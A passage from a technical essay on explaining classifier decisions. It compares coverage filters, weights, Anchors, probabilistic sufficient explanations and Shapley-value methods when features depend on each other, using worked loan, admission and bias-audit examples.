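With equal weights, the selected explanations are the shortest ones. Unequal weights break most ties regardless of what the weights represent, so random weights might have shortened the lists about as much. The weights came from software rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred the remaining explanations.

Weights don't remove redundancy reliably either. If "pregnant" has a lower weight than "female", the software returns {pregnant}. Excluding a feature works better when the user knows about the dependency. Ben's bank could exclude "defaulted", for example, and keep "missed a payment". But excluding a feature that the classifier uses can leave only a superfluous explanation. For the classifier "not f1", excluding f1 leaves only {f2 = 0}.

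The formula in the second row, which the paper calls a constraint, restricts the explanations rather than the inputs. Entering the dependency "if pregnant, then female" there would make the software wrongly reject {missed a payment}, because missing a payment doesn't imply anything about sex or pregnancy.

According to PyXAI's *Preferences* page, the library lets users weight features, rank them in tiers and exclude them, and it returns an empty list if the exclusions leave no explanation. It orders tiers from most to least preferred, the reverse of the paper's order, so anyone copying a ranking between them needs to reverse it.

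### Ranges instead of exact values

Besides using preferences to choose among existing explanations, an explainer can make each explanation more general. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man whom a model considers at risk of a disease because he is 1.82 m tall and weighs 90 kg. Like Alice's exact income of $45,000, these values cover very few people. A more general explanation might cover anyone who is between 1.80 and 2.50 m tall and weighs between 90 and 150 kg.

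Formally, a widened explanation replaces each value in an AXp with a set of values Eᵢ that includes the original one. If X is the set of features in the AXp, it must satisfy

∀y ∈ 𝔽: (yᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in X) → κ(y) = κ(x)

and no set Eᵢ can grow without breaking this guarantee. Researchers introduced these "inflated" explanations before 2025. The 2025 paper adds a method for finding the largest one, which it calls the most general explanation. It measures size by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that the explanation covers.

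The method uses two solvers. One proposes the largest region that contains the input and that earlier counterexamples haven't ruled out. The other searches that region for an input with a different decision. Suppose a model predicts high risk for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg, and the patient is 65 and weighs 85 kg.

| Round | Proposed region | Size | Counterexample |
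|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any age, any weight | 100% | someone under 60 |
| 2 | age 60 to 80, any weight | 33% | someone under 80 kg |
| 3 | age 60 to 80, weight 80 to 150 kg | 23% | none |

The final region is the largest correct one because the first solver always proposes the largest region still available. But in the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and with the number of values each can take.

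Izza and colleagues tested the method on 12 numerical datasets, with 25 inputs from each. The table shows five of the results for random forests.

| Dataset | Size of an ordinary widened explanation | Size of the most general one | Average time for the most general one |
|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 97 seconds |
| banknote | 11.8% | 24.1% | 21 seconds |
| bupa | 0.4% | 4.2% | 13 seconds |
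| iris | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| wine | 1.5% | 3.5% | 196 seconds |

With the fastest solver, every search finished within the 15-minute limit. Computing an ordinary widened explanation took less than a second, and on datasets such as iris that explanation was almost as general as the one the search found.

Widening deals well with dependencies that come from encoding. If income is one feature with a range, "at least $40,000" and "at least $30,000" can't appear as separate reasons. If month is one feature with 12 values, {January} widens to "any month except June, July and August".

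Izza and colleagues' rule prefers the explanation that covers the largest ranges of feature values. It doesn't account for dependencies between separate features, such as sex and pregnancy. {female} and {pregnant} tie under this rule because each covers half of a yes/no range. Izza and colleagues also define a version that measures size by the share of training records in each range. If half the records are of women and 2% are of pregnant people, this version correctly chooses {female}.

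But the measure still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent. In the master's admission example, suppose 30% of applicants have a computer-science degree and 50% have taken both programming and algorithmics, with nobody taking only one of the two. The explanation with both classes covers more people, but multiplying the shares gives 50% × 50% = 25% for the two classes, compared with 30% for the degree. The mark is in both explanations, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The measure therefore chooses the explanation with the degree, which is redundant.

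Counting real cases avoids this error because the data already reflect the dependencies. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues look for explanations that are strictly correct and also cover enough reference cases supplied by the user. This requirement moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as the coverage check.

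### Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, also aims for wide coverage but relaxes the guarantee. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the method as a search for a rule that applies to the input being explained and whose precision reaches a chosen threshold with high statistical confidence. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that receive the same decision as the input being explained. Among the rules that meet the threshold, Anchors aims for the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of all inputs a rule applies to.

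Anchors favours rules that apply to more inputs. An explanation that subsumes another applies to at least as many inputs, so Anchors tends to choose {female} over {pregnant}. But it returns only one rule, so it also drops independent reasons. Gorji and Rubin point out that Anchors has no equivalent of subsumption, can miss valid explanations, and doesn't explicitly handle constraints.

The result also depends on how the software generates the inputs it uses to measure precision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Anchors uses a distribution closely related to LIME's. If the generator changes each feature independently, it will produce impossible inputs, such as husbands who aren't married, and these can lower a rule's precision.

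In experiments in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), Anchors exceeded its default precision threshold of 0.95, while PyXAI's sufficient explanations almost always had a precision of 1. This difference can matter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the classifier could be a decision tree of any size, a rule is informative about it when the rule's precision is 1, but not when it is lower.

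Anchors for different people can also contradict each other, like the earlier explanations for the mouse and the eagle. In 2025, Siala and colleagues repeated the original 2018 experiments on income, recidivism and loan data and found conflicting anchors for every dataset and model. Random forests often had the smallest share of conflicts and logistic regression the largest.

### Weighing inputs by their probability

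A strict explanation fails if it has a single counterexample, however rare. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) instead uses a model of how likely each combination of features is. It treats the features outside the explanation as missing and looks for a simple set of literals that makes the decision very likely. In the paper's experiments, this method had advantages over Anchors and strict logical explanations.

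*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives a general form of the requirement. For a distribution D over inputs and a threshold δ, a set of literals E is δ-sufficient when

Pr(κ(z) = κ(x) | E(z)) ≥ δ, with z drawn from D

If D gives a positive probability to every possible input and no others, setting δ = 1 requires the same guarantee as a constrained explanation (AXpc).

Lowering δ slightly can make an explanation much shorter. In an example from *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), a strict explanation has 251 literals, covering one crucial feature and any 250 others. If there are 1,000 other features, each independently equal to 1 half the time, about 500 of them will equal 1, so the crucial feature alone is enough to give the decision with probability above 0.999999.

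That figure depends on the features being independent, which the paper assumes by drawing the free features uniformly. If the 1,000 features always had the same value as each other, they would all equal 0 half the time, and the same one-literal explanation would hold with probability only 0.5. A probabilistic explanation can be badly wrong if the distribution leaves out the dependencies.

Probabilities also complicate the search. With strict explanations, one deletion pass is enough because removing a literal never strengthens the guarantee, but removing a literal can raise a probability. Suppose three committee members vote independently, each with an even chance of voting yes, and a proposal passes by two votes to one despite Carol's no. {Carol voted no, Alan voted yes} makes passing 50% likely. Removing Carol's vote, which counts against the result, leaves {Alan voted yes}, which makes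 passing 75% likely.

Two later papers extend the idea. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains neural networks to produce short sufficient explanations along with their predictions, and reports that this is more efficient than explaining a finished network. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, derive an upper limit on the probability that any explanation can reach. The limit is 1 for a table with a fixed set of features, since the whole instance is always sufficient, but it can be lower for text. For example, the word "great" can't guarantee a positive review, because it also appears in "not great". Nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets they examined contained inputs for which no strict explanation exists.

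### Dependencies that usually hold

Probabilities are most useful for dependencies with exceptions. In Dana's case, the false rule that all homeowners are employed shortened her explanation to {owns a home}. Dropping the rule restores the guarantee but ignores the fact that most homeowners are employed. If 5% of homeowners are retired and the rest have jobs, a probabilistic explainer can report that {owns a home} leads to approval 95% of the time.

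The choice of threshold also determines whether a gratuitous explanation appears. For example, two binary features, f1 and f2, could each equal 1 with probability 0.5 and agree 95% of the time, with a classifier that outputs f1.

| Input (f1, f2) | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 47.5% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2.5% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5% | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 47.5% | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 with probability 1 given {f1 = 1}. Given {f2 = 1}, the output is 1 with probability 47.5 / (47.5 + 2.5) = 0.95, although the classifier ignores f2.

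| Threshold | Smallest explanations that pass |
|---|---|
| above 0.95 | {f1 = 1} |
| above 0.5, up to 0.95 | {f1 = 1}, {f2 = 1} |
| 0.5 or below | the empty set |

A hard constraint that the two features always agree would make {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1} equivalent, so the coverage filter could not distinguish them. A threshold of 0.99 makes it possible to distinguish them because it uses the 5% of cases in which they differ.

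The rate of agreement isn't enough to choose a threshold. If the features still agree 95% of the time but each equals 1 only 10% of the time, the probabilities change.

| How often each feature equals 1 | Probability for {f2 = 1} on (1, 1) | Probability for {f2 = 0} on (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.97 |

With the rarer feature, a threshold of 0.95 removes the gratuitous explanation for people with the value 1 but keeps it for people with the value 0.

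An explanation with a high probability can also be wrong for everyone in a particular group. For example, {owns a home} is right for 95% of homeowners but wrong for every retired homeowner.

Thresholds don't help with dependencies that have no exceptions. For the classifier "not f1", where f1 = 1 forces f2 = 1, the superfluous explanation {f2 = 0} has probability 1 and passes every threshold.

### One refusal under each rule

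Ben's case shows how the rules differ. As before, the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment or an income below $20,000, and Ben has missed a payment, defaulted and earns $18,000. Suppose he also received a letter offering debt advice, which the bank sends mostly to people with missed payments or low incomes. The classifier uses neither the default nor the letter. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 applicants.

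| Fact about Ben | Applicants it applies to | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| missed a payment | 200 | 200 |
| defaulted | 40 | 40 |
| income below $20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| received the letter | 240 | 230 (95.8%) |

His AXpcs over the possible inputs are {missed a payment}, {defaulted} and {income below $20,000}. The table applies each rule to these inputs, assuming that incomes range from $0 to $100,000 and that Anchors and the probabilistic method use the figures above.

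| Rule | Explanations kept | Guarantee | Removes "defaulted"? | Keeps both real reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage filter | {missed a payment}, {income below $20,000} | strict | yes | yes |
| Fewest literals | {missed a payment}, {defaulted}, {income below $20,000} | strict | no | yes |
| Lowest weight, if "defaulted" has the lowest | {defaulted} | strict | no | no |
| Largest region, by share of each feature's range | {missed a payment} or {defaulted} | strict | by chance | no |
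| Largest region, by share of the data | {missed a payment} | strict | yes | no |
| Most reference cases covered | {missed a payment} | strict | yes | no |
| Anchors, threshold 0.95 | {received the letter} | at least 95% | yes | no |
| Anchors, threshold 0.99 | {missed a payment} | at least 99% | yes | no |
| Probability of at least 0.95, fewest literals | all four facts, separately | at least 95% | no | yes |
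| Probability of at least 0.99, fewest literals | {missed a payment}, {defaulted}, {income below $20,000} | at least 99% | no | yes |

At a threshold of 0.95, Anchors chooses the letter over missed payments because the letter applies to more applicants (24% compared with 20%), so Ben would learn nothing about how to get a loan.

Only the coverage filter removes the default and keeps both real reasons. Ignoring the constraint gives the same two explanations here, but it doesn't remove redundant ones such as {pregnant}.

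A practitioner can combine the rules, but the order can change the result. If they apply the coverage filter first and then choose by weight or length, Ben will never see {defaulted}. If they apply the weights first, {defaulted} may be the only explanation left, with no other to use in a pairwise comparison.

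## When a filter keeps the wrong explanation

Applying the coverage filter first protects Ben only if the filter keeps the right explanations. Sometimes it doesn't, because it keeps the most general explanation, and that explanation can rest on a gratuitous correlation between features and decisions. Cooper and Amgoud write that subsumption is "powerful enough to detect gratuitous correlations", and in most of the examples so far it was.

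### A feature the classifier never reads

In an invented example, a classifier outputs "f1 or f2". A third feature, p, always equals "f1 or f2", so only four of the eight inputs are possible. The classifier never reads p, so changing p alone never changes the output.

| Input (f1, f2, p) | Output | Covered by {f1 = 1}? | Covered by {f2 = 1}? | Covered by {p = 1}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no | no | no |
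| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

On the input (1, 1, 1), each of the three literals guarantees output 1 over the possible inputs. The explanations {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1} cover two possible inputs each. {p = 1} covers three, including all those that the other two cover, so the filter removes the other two and keeps only {p = 1}. Both removed explanations describe the classifier's rule, while {p = 1} is correct only because of a dependency.

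Ben could have the same problem. Suppose a clerk sets a "risk flag" on the record of everyone who has missed a payment or earns less than $20,000, and on no other record. The coverage filter kept both of Ben's real reasons when the data had no flag column, but now it keeps only the explanation that he has a flag. The classifier ignores the flag, so the bank will refuse him again even if he persuades the clerk to remove it.

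Whether the filter fails depends on the direction of the dependency. In the earlier example, a master's degree implies a bachelor's, so the explanation with the unused feature was narrower and the filter removed it. Here the used features imply the unused one, so the explanation with the unused feature is broader and the filter keeps it.

Cooper and Amgoud's three examples of superfluous, redundant and exponentially many explanations could not have revealed this problem. In each example, an explanation based on a feature that the classifier uses covers every possible input with the decision being explained, so no other explanation can cover more.

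In the paper's five-feature example, f5 = 1 exactly when at least two of f1 to f4 equal 1. Suppose the classifier instead counts the 1s among f1 to f4 and ignores f5. The possible inputs and their outputs stay the same, so the filter still keeps {f5 = 1} and drops the six pairs, such as {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}. But now the pairs describe how the classifier decides, and {f5 = 1} is superfluous.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A learning algorithm with access to p would probably use it, since p predicts the output perfectly. The risk is greater when people wrote the classifier's rules by hand, or when the explainer works from a table with more columns than the model uses. But p can displace {f1 = 1} without matching the output exactly, as long as it guarantees the decision, equals 1 whenever f1 does, and equals 1 for at least one other possible input.

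### Two classifiers that agree on every possible input

Comparing coverage more carefully would not help, because the possible inputs don't contain the necessary information. We can compare two classifiers under the earlier constraint that f1 = 1 forces f2 = 1.

| Input (f1, f2) | Possible? | "not f1" | "not f1 or not f2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 0 | 1 |
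| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 |

The classifiers "not f1" and "not f1 or not f2" differ only on (1, 0), which cannot occur. On the input (0, 0), {f2 = 0} is superfluous for "not f1", which ignores f2. For "not f1 or not f2" it is an ordinary AXp, because f2 = 0 guarantees output 1 even without the constraint. So whether {f2 = 0} is superfluous depends on the output for an impossible input.

Gorji and Rubin require that reasons never depend on the classifier's outputs for impossible inputs, so two classifiers that agree on every possible input must have the same reasons. An explainer that meets this requirement has to keep {f2 = 0} for both classifiers or remove it for both, regardless of which one uses f2.

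The coverage filter cannot reliably detect superfluous explanations because it meets the requirement. Cooper and Amgoud first define a classifier over all instances, but redefine it over only the possible inputs when they introduce coverage. Under the second definition, the two classifiers in the table are the same function, so it no longer makes sense to say that one of them ignores f2.

There is a good case for Gorji and Rubin's requirement. Correct training data contain no impossible inputs, so a model's outputs for such inputs depend largely on arbitrary details of the learning algorithm. Without the requirement, two banks that make the same decision about every real applicant could explain those decisions differently.

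The case against it is that constraints can be false and records can contain errors. If a clerk's mistake produces the record (1, 0), one classifier outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. Someone who wants to predict the output for such a record needs to know which features the classifier reads.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, use the stricter standard, under which two trees are predictively equivalent only if they agree at every point of the feature space. Equivalent trees have the same AXps, even if they are built differently, because the definition of an AXp refers only to outputs. "Not f1" and "not f1 or not f2" are not equivalent under this standard.

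### Short explanations and general ones

Generality can also conflict with brevity. Gorji and Rubin's head-injury patient has a short reason that includes "age group 1" and a longer one that replaces this with "not age group 6, not age group 7". Gorji and Rubin report both, but the coverage filter would delete the short one because the longer one strictly subsumes it.

The data have seven age groups, and the longer reason applies to five of them, so it covers five times as many possible inputs as the shorter one. A doctor who wants to know which other patients would get the same prediction should prefer the longer reason. The patient may well prefer the shorter one, since "not in group 6 or 7" is a roundabout way to state an age.

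Part of this conflict comes from the encoding. If the explainer stores age as one feature with seven values, the only available literal about this patient's age is "age group = 1", so the longer reason can't be written and the filter keeps the shorter one. The tree makes the same predictions with either encoding. Whoever chooses the encoding also chooses between a short explanation and a general one, probably without noticing.

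### Equal coverage and protected attributes

Like Gorji and Rubin, the preferred filter chooses arbitrarily between explanations with equal coverage. This is harmless when the explanations are "January" and "none of the other eleven months", but it can matter a great deal when one of them mentions a protected attribute.

Suppose a firm recruits only from a girls' school and a boys' school, and its classifier rejects every applicant whose recorded sex is female. For a rejected woman, {female} and {attended the girls' school} have the same coverage. If the software shows only the school, the rejection appears to be based on her school. If the classifier instead uses the school and the software shows {female}, the firm appears to use the sex column, which its classifier doesn't use, although it rejects the same people either way.

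In the extreme case, all the features always equal each other, so the only possible inputs are all 0s and all 1s. Suppose the classifier outputs the value of one feature. On the input of all 1s, every literal is sufficient by itself and has the same coverage, so the filter could keep any of them. With 20 features, a random choice has only a 5% chance of picking the feature that the classifier reads.

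No explainer that considers only possible inputs can solve this problem. Suppose f1 and f2 are always equal, one classifier outputs f1, and another outputs f2. The classifiers agree on every possible input, so the explainer must give both the same explanations. If it may mention only features that the classifier uses, these shared explanations can't include f2, which the first classifier doesn't use, or f1, which the second doesn't use, so the explainer has nothing to mention.

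Selecting one explanation can also make a test for bias fail. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased, meaning that changing only protected features could reverse it, exactly when every sufficient reason contains a protected feature. In their example, an applicant, Lisa, has two sufficient reasons for admission, only one of which contains a protected feature. Her admission is unbiased, because anyone with the same unprotected characteristics would also get in. But the reason with the protected feature shows that the classifier can make a biased decision about someone else. An auditor who saw only that reason would wrongly conclude that Lisa's admission was biased, and one who saw only the other reason would miss the classifier's bias.

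The dependency between school and sex makes the test even less reliable. The table applies the test to a woman the firm's classifier rejects because of her recorded sex.

| List that the auditor sees | Does every explanation contain a protected feature? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| AXps over all inputs: {female} | yes | biased |
| AXpcs: {female}, {attended the girls' school} | no | unbiased |
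| Preferred filter, if it keeps {female} | yes | biased |
| Preferred filter, if it keeps {attended the girls' school} | no | unbiased |

Darwiche and Hirth's theorem concerns AXps over all inputs, so the first row is the correct use of the test. Even then, the test would clear a firm whose classifier uses the school and rejects the same women. It can also raise a false alarm, as with the pregnant woman's bonus described earlier.

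*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) deals with the disguised case. It defines a proxy variable in terms of background knowledge, meaning constraints that real individuals satisfy. It proves that no proxy variable exists if the protected variable does not appear in these constraints. An auditor who leaves out the rule linking school and sex would therefore find no proxy, even though the school column identifies every woman.

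### The same dispute over feature scores

Researchers who score features instead of listing sufficient sets of literals disagree about the same problem. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from game theory. They reveal an input's features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

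The dispute is over how to fill in the features that the software hasn't yet revealed. The interventional (or marginal) method draws their values from the data without regard to the revealed ones, so it can produce impossible inputs. The conditional (or observational) method draws them only from cases that match the revealed values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which the methods disagree. A model outputs x1, and x2 always equals x1. The table shows the scores for this model and for the earlier counterexample, assuming all possible inputs are equally likely.

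| Model and input | Interventional scores | Conditional scores | Preferred filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x1" on (1, 1) | x1: 0.5, x2: 0 | x1: 0.25, x2: 0.25 | {x1 = 1} or {x2 = 1} |
| "f1 or f2" on (1, 1, 1) | f1: 0.125, f2: 0.125, p: 0 | about 0.083 each | {p = 1} |

In both rows, the conditional method gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. In the second row, the coverage filter gives all the credit to that feature, p.

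*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between interventional and conditional scores. Interventional scores are true to the model because a feature that the model ignores always scores zero, while conditional scores are true to the data because they reflect how the features vary together.

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should show how changing an input to the algorithm changes its output. They distinguish a person's real characteristics, which may constrain one another, from the numbers typed into the program, which can be in any combination. The interventional method therefore needs no theory of how the real characteristics affect each other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that this method can also show a developer whether a model uses body mass index (BMI) or weight.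 The conditional method spreads the credit over both.

Chen and colleagues tested the two methods on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced as many as ten, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking. This supports the idea that someone contesting a refusal needs to know which features the model uses, but the result follows almost directly from the setup. In a linear model like theirs, setting a feature to its average changes the model's score by exactly the feature's interventional score.

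In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to informative genes that the model had ignored. A biologist looking for genes to test cares little which gene in a group the model picked. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a different model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

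The data side's strongest argument is that interventional scores let a developer conceal a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that if other features determine a person's gender, a developer can rewrite a model so that it doesn't use gender directly but makes the same predictions for every real person. The interventional score for gender falls to zero, while the conditional scores stay the same. In a test on census data, the paper's team retrained an income model with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model's predictions matched the old one's on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but the conditional explanations of the two models were similar.

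*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an even more blatant manipulation. The models rely solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real inputs, but researchers made the interventional scores for that feature vanish by changing only how the models behave on unrealistic inputs.

Conditional scores can also reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without BMI and found that BMI still received credit because it correlates with features the model uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that such indirect influence can help diagnose cases like redlining, in which a model uses an undesirable proxy.

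Each side tends to measure success by its own standard. Janzing and colleagues used linear models in their experiments and counted any departure from the interventional formula as an error. Frye and colleagues created artificial outliers by breaking the usual pattern in five of 20 features, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores. By this measure, the interventional method was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. But this test favours the conditional method, because the data determine which features make a case unusual.

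A method cannot always consider only possible inputs, give ignored features a score of zero, and have its scores add up to the required total. If x1 and x2 are always equal, a method that considers only possible inputs must give the same scores to a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2. Each model ignores one of the features, so if ignored features must score zero, both scores have to be zero. But on the input (1, 1) they have to add up to 0.5.

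Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) use explicit dependencies in *RelShap*, much as constrained explanations do. Their software finds rules such as "age determines life stage" and scores features using only combinations of values that obey these rules. They tested it on an artificial model that depends only on age for possible inputs but also on life stage for impossible ones.

| Method | Share of evaluated feature subsets that broke the rule |
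|---|---|
| Standard SHAP (interventional) | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap (keeps close to the data) | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always ranked age first, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first. However, the test covers only one direction of the dependency. Suppose a model with these two features used only life stage. Fixing someone's age would still determine the output, so RelShap would by definition split the credit equally between the two features, although the model ignores age. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the scores more useful, and they warn that false dependencies found in small datasets would carry over into the explanations.

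*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete. This is because retraining can produce similarly accurate models that rank two such features in opposite orders. A fixed ranking then contradicts one of the models, unless it leaves the two features tied. In the paper's credit example, income is the top feature in about half of the retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio is the top feature in the other half. The paper recommends averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. The equivalent for abductive explanations is to show all the explanations in a group with equal coverage instead of one arbitrary representative.

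Several recent papers choose between the methods by purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers interventional scores natural for debugging and conditional scores natural for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes a similar view and notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to interventional scores. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) can only be true to the data, because it estimates scores from the data and predictions without access to the model.

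### Checks before use

**It helps to label the features that the classifier never uses.** The feature test described earlier finds them. Labeling them is better than deleting every explanation that contains them, since some of those explanations, such as {January}, are still useful. Ben's explanation could read "risk flag (not used by the classifier)", which would prompt him to ask what the flag is based on.

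For explanations that must describe the classifier, the software can exclude features that the classifier never reads, then apply the coverage filter. It will always find an explanation, because the features that the classifier does read determine its output. In the counterexample, this returns {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1}. An explanation can still include a feature that the classifier reads only for other decisions, so a reviewer should also apply the stricter test described earlier.

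The software should be able to list, on request, the explanations that the filter removed because of equal coverage. There may be too many to show everyone, but the software should check protected attributes automatically. For each protected attribute, a solver can test whether all the possible inputs that an explanation covers share the same value. In the firm's case, this would show that {attended the girls' school} applies only to women.

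The choice of rule should depend on the purpose. The table applies different rules to Ben, whose record now includes the risk flag, and to the pregnant woman who received a bonus for meeting her goals.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Ben's refusal | The bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the classifier | AXps over all inputs | {missed a payment}, {income below $20,000} | {female, met her goals} |
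| Contesting a decision | Coverage filter over the possible inputs, using only features that the classifier reads | {missed a payment}, {income below $20,000} | {met her goals} |
| Describing who receives a decision | Coverage filter over the possible inputs, using all features | {risk flag} | {met her goals} |

A developer should see "female" in the bonus explanation, because it shows that the classifier would mishandle a record that wrongly describes a man as pregnant. The employee doesn't need to see it. {risk flag} is useless to Ben, but it is an excellent summary for a manager who wants to know which applicants the bank refuses.

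These checks apply to one version of a classifier. Retraining can change which of several correlated features the classifier uses, so the software has to rerun the feature test after each retraining.
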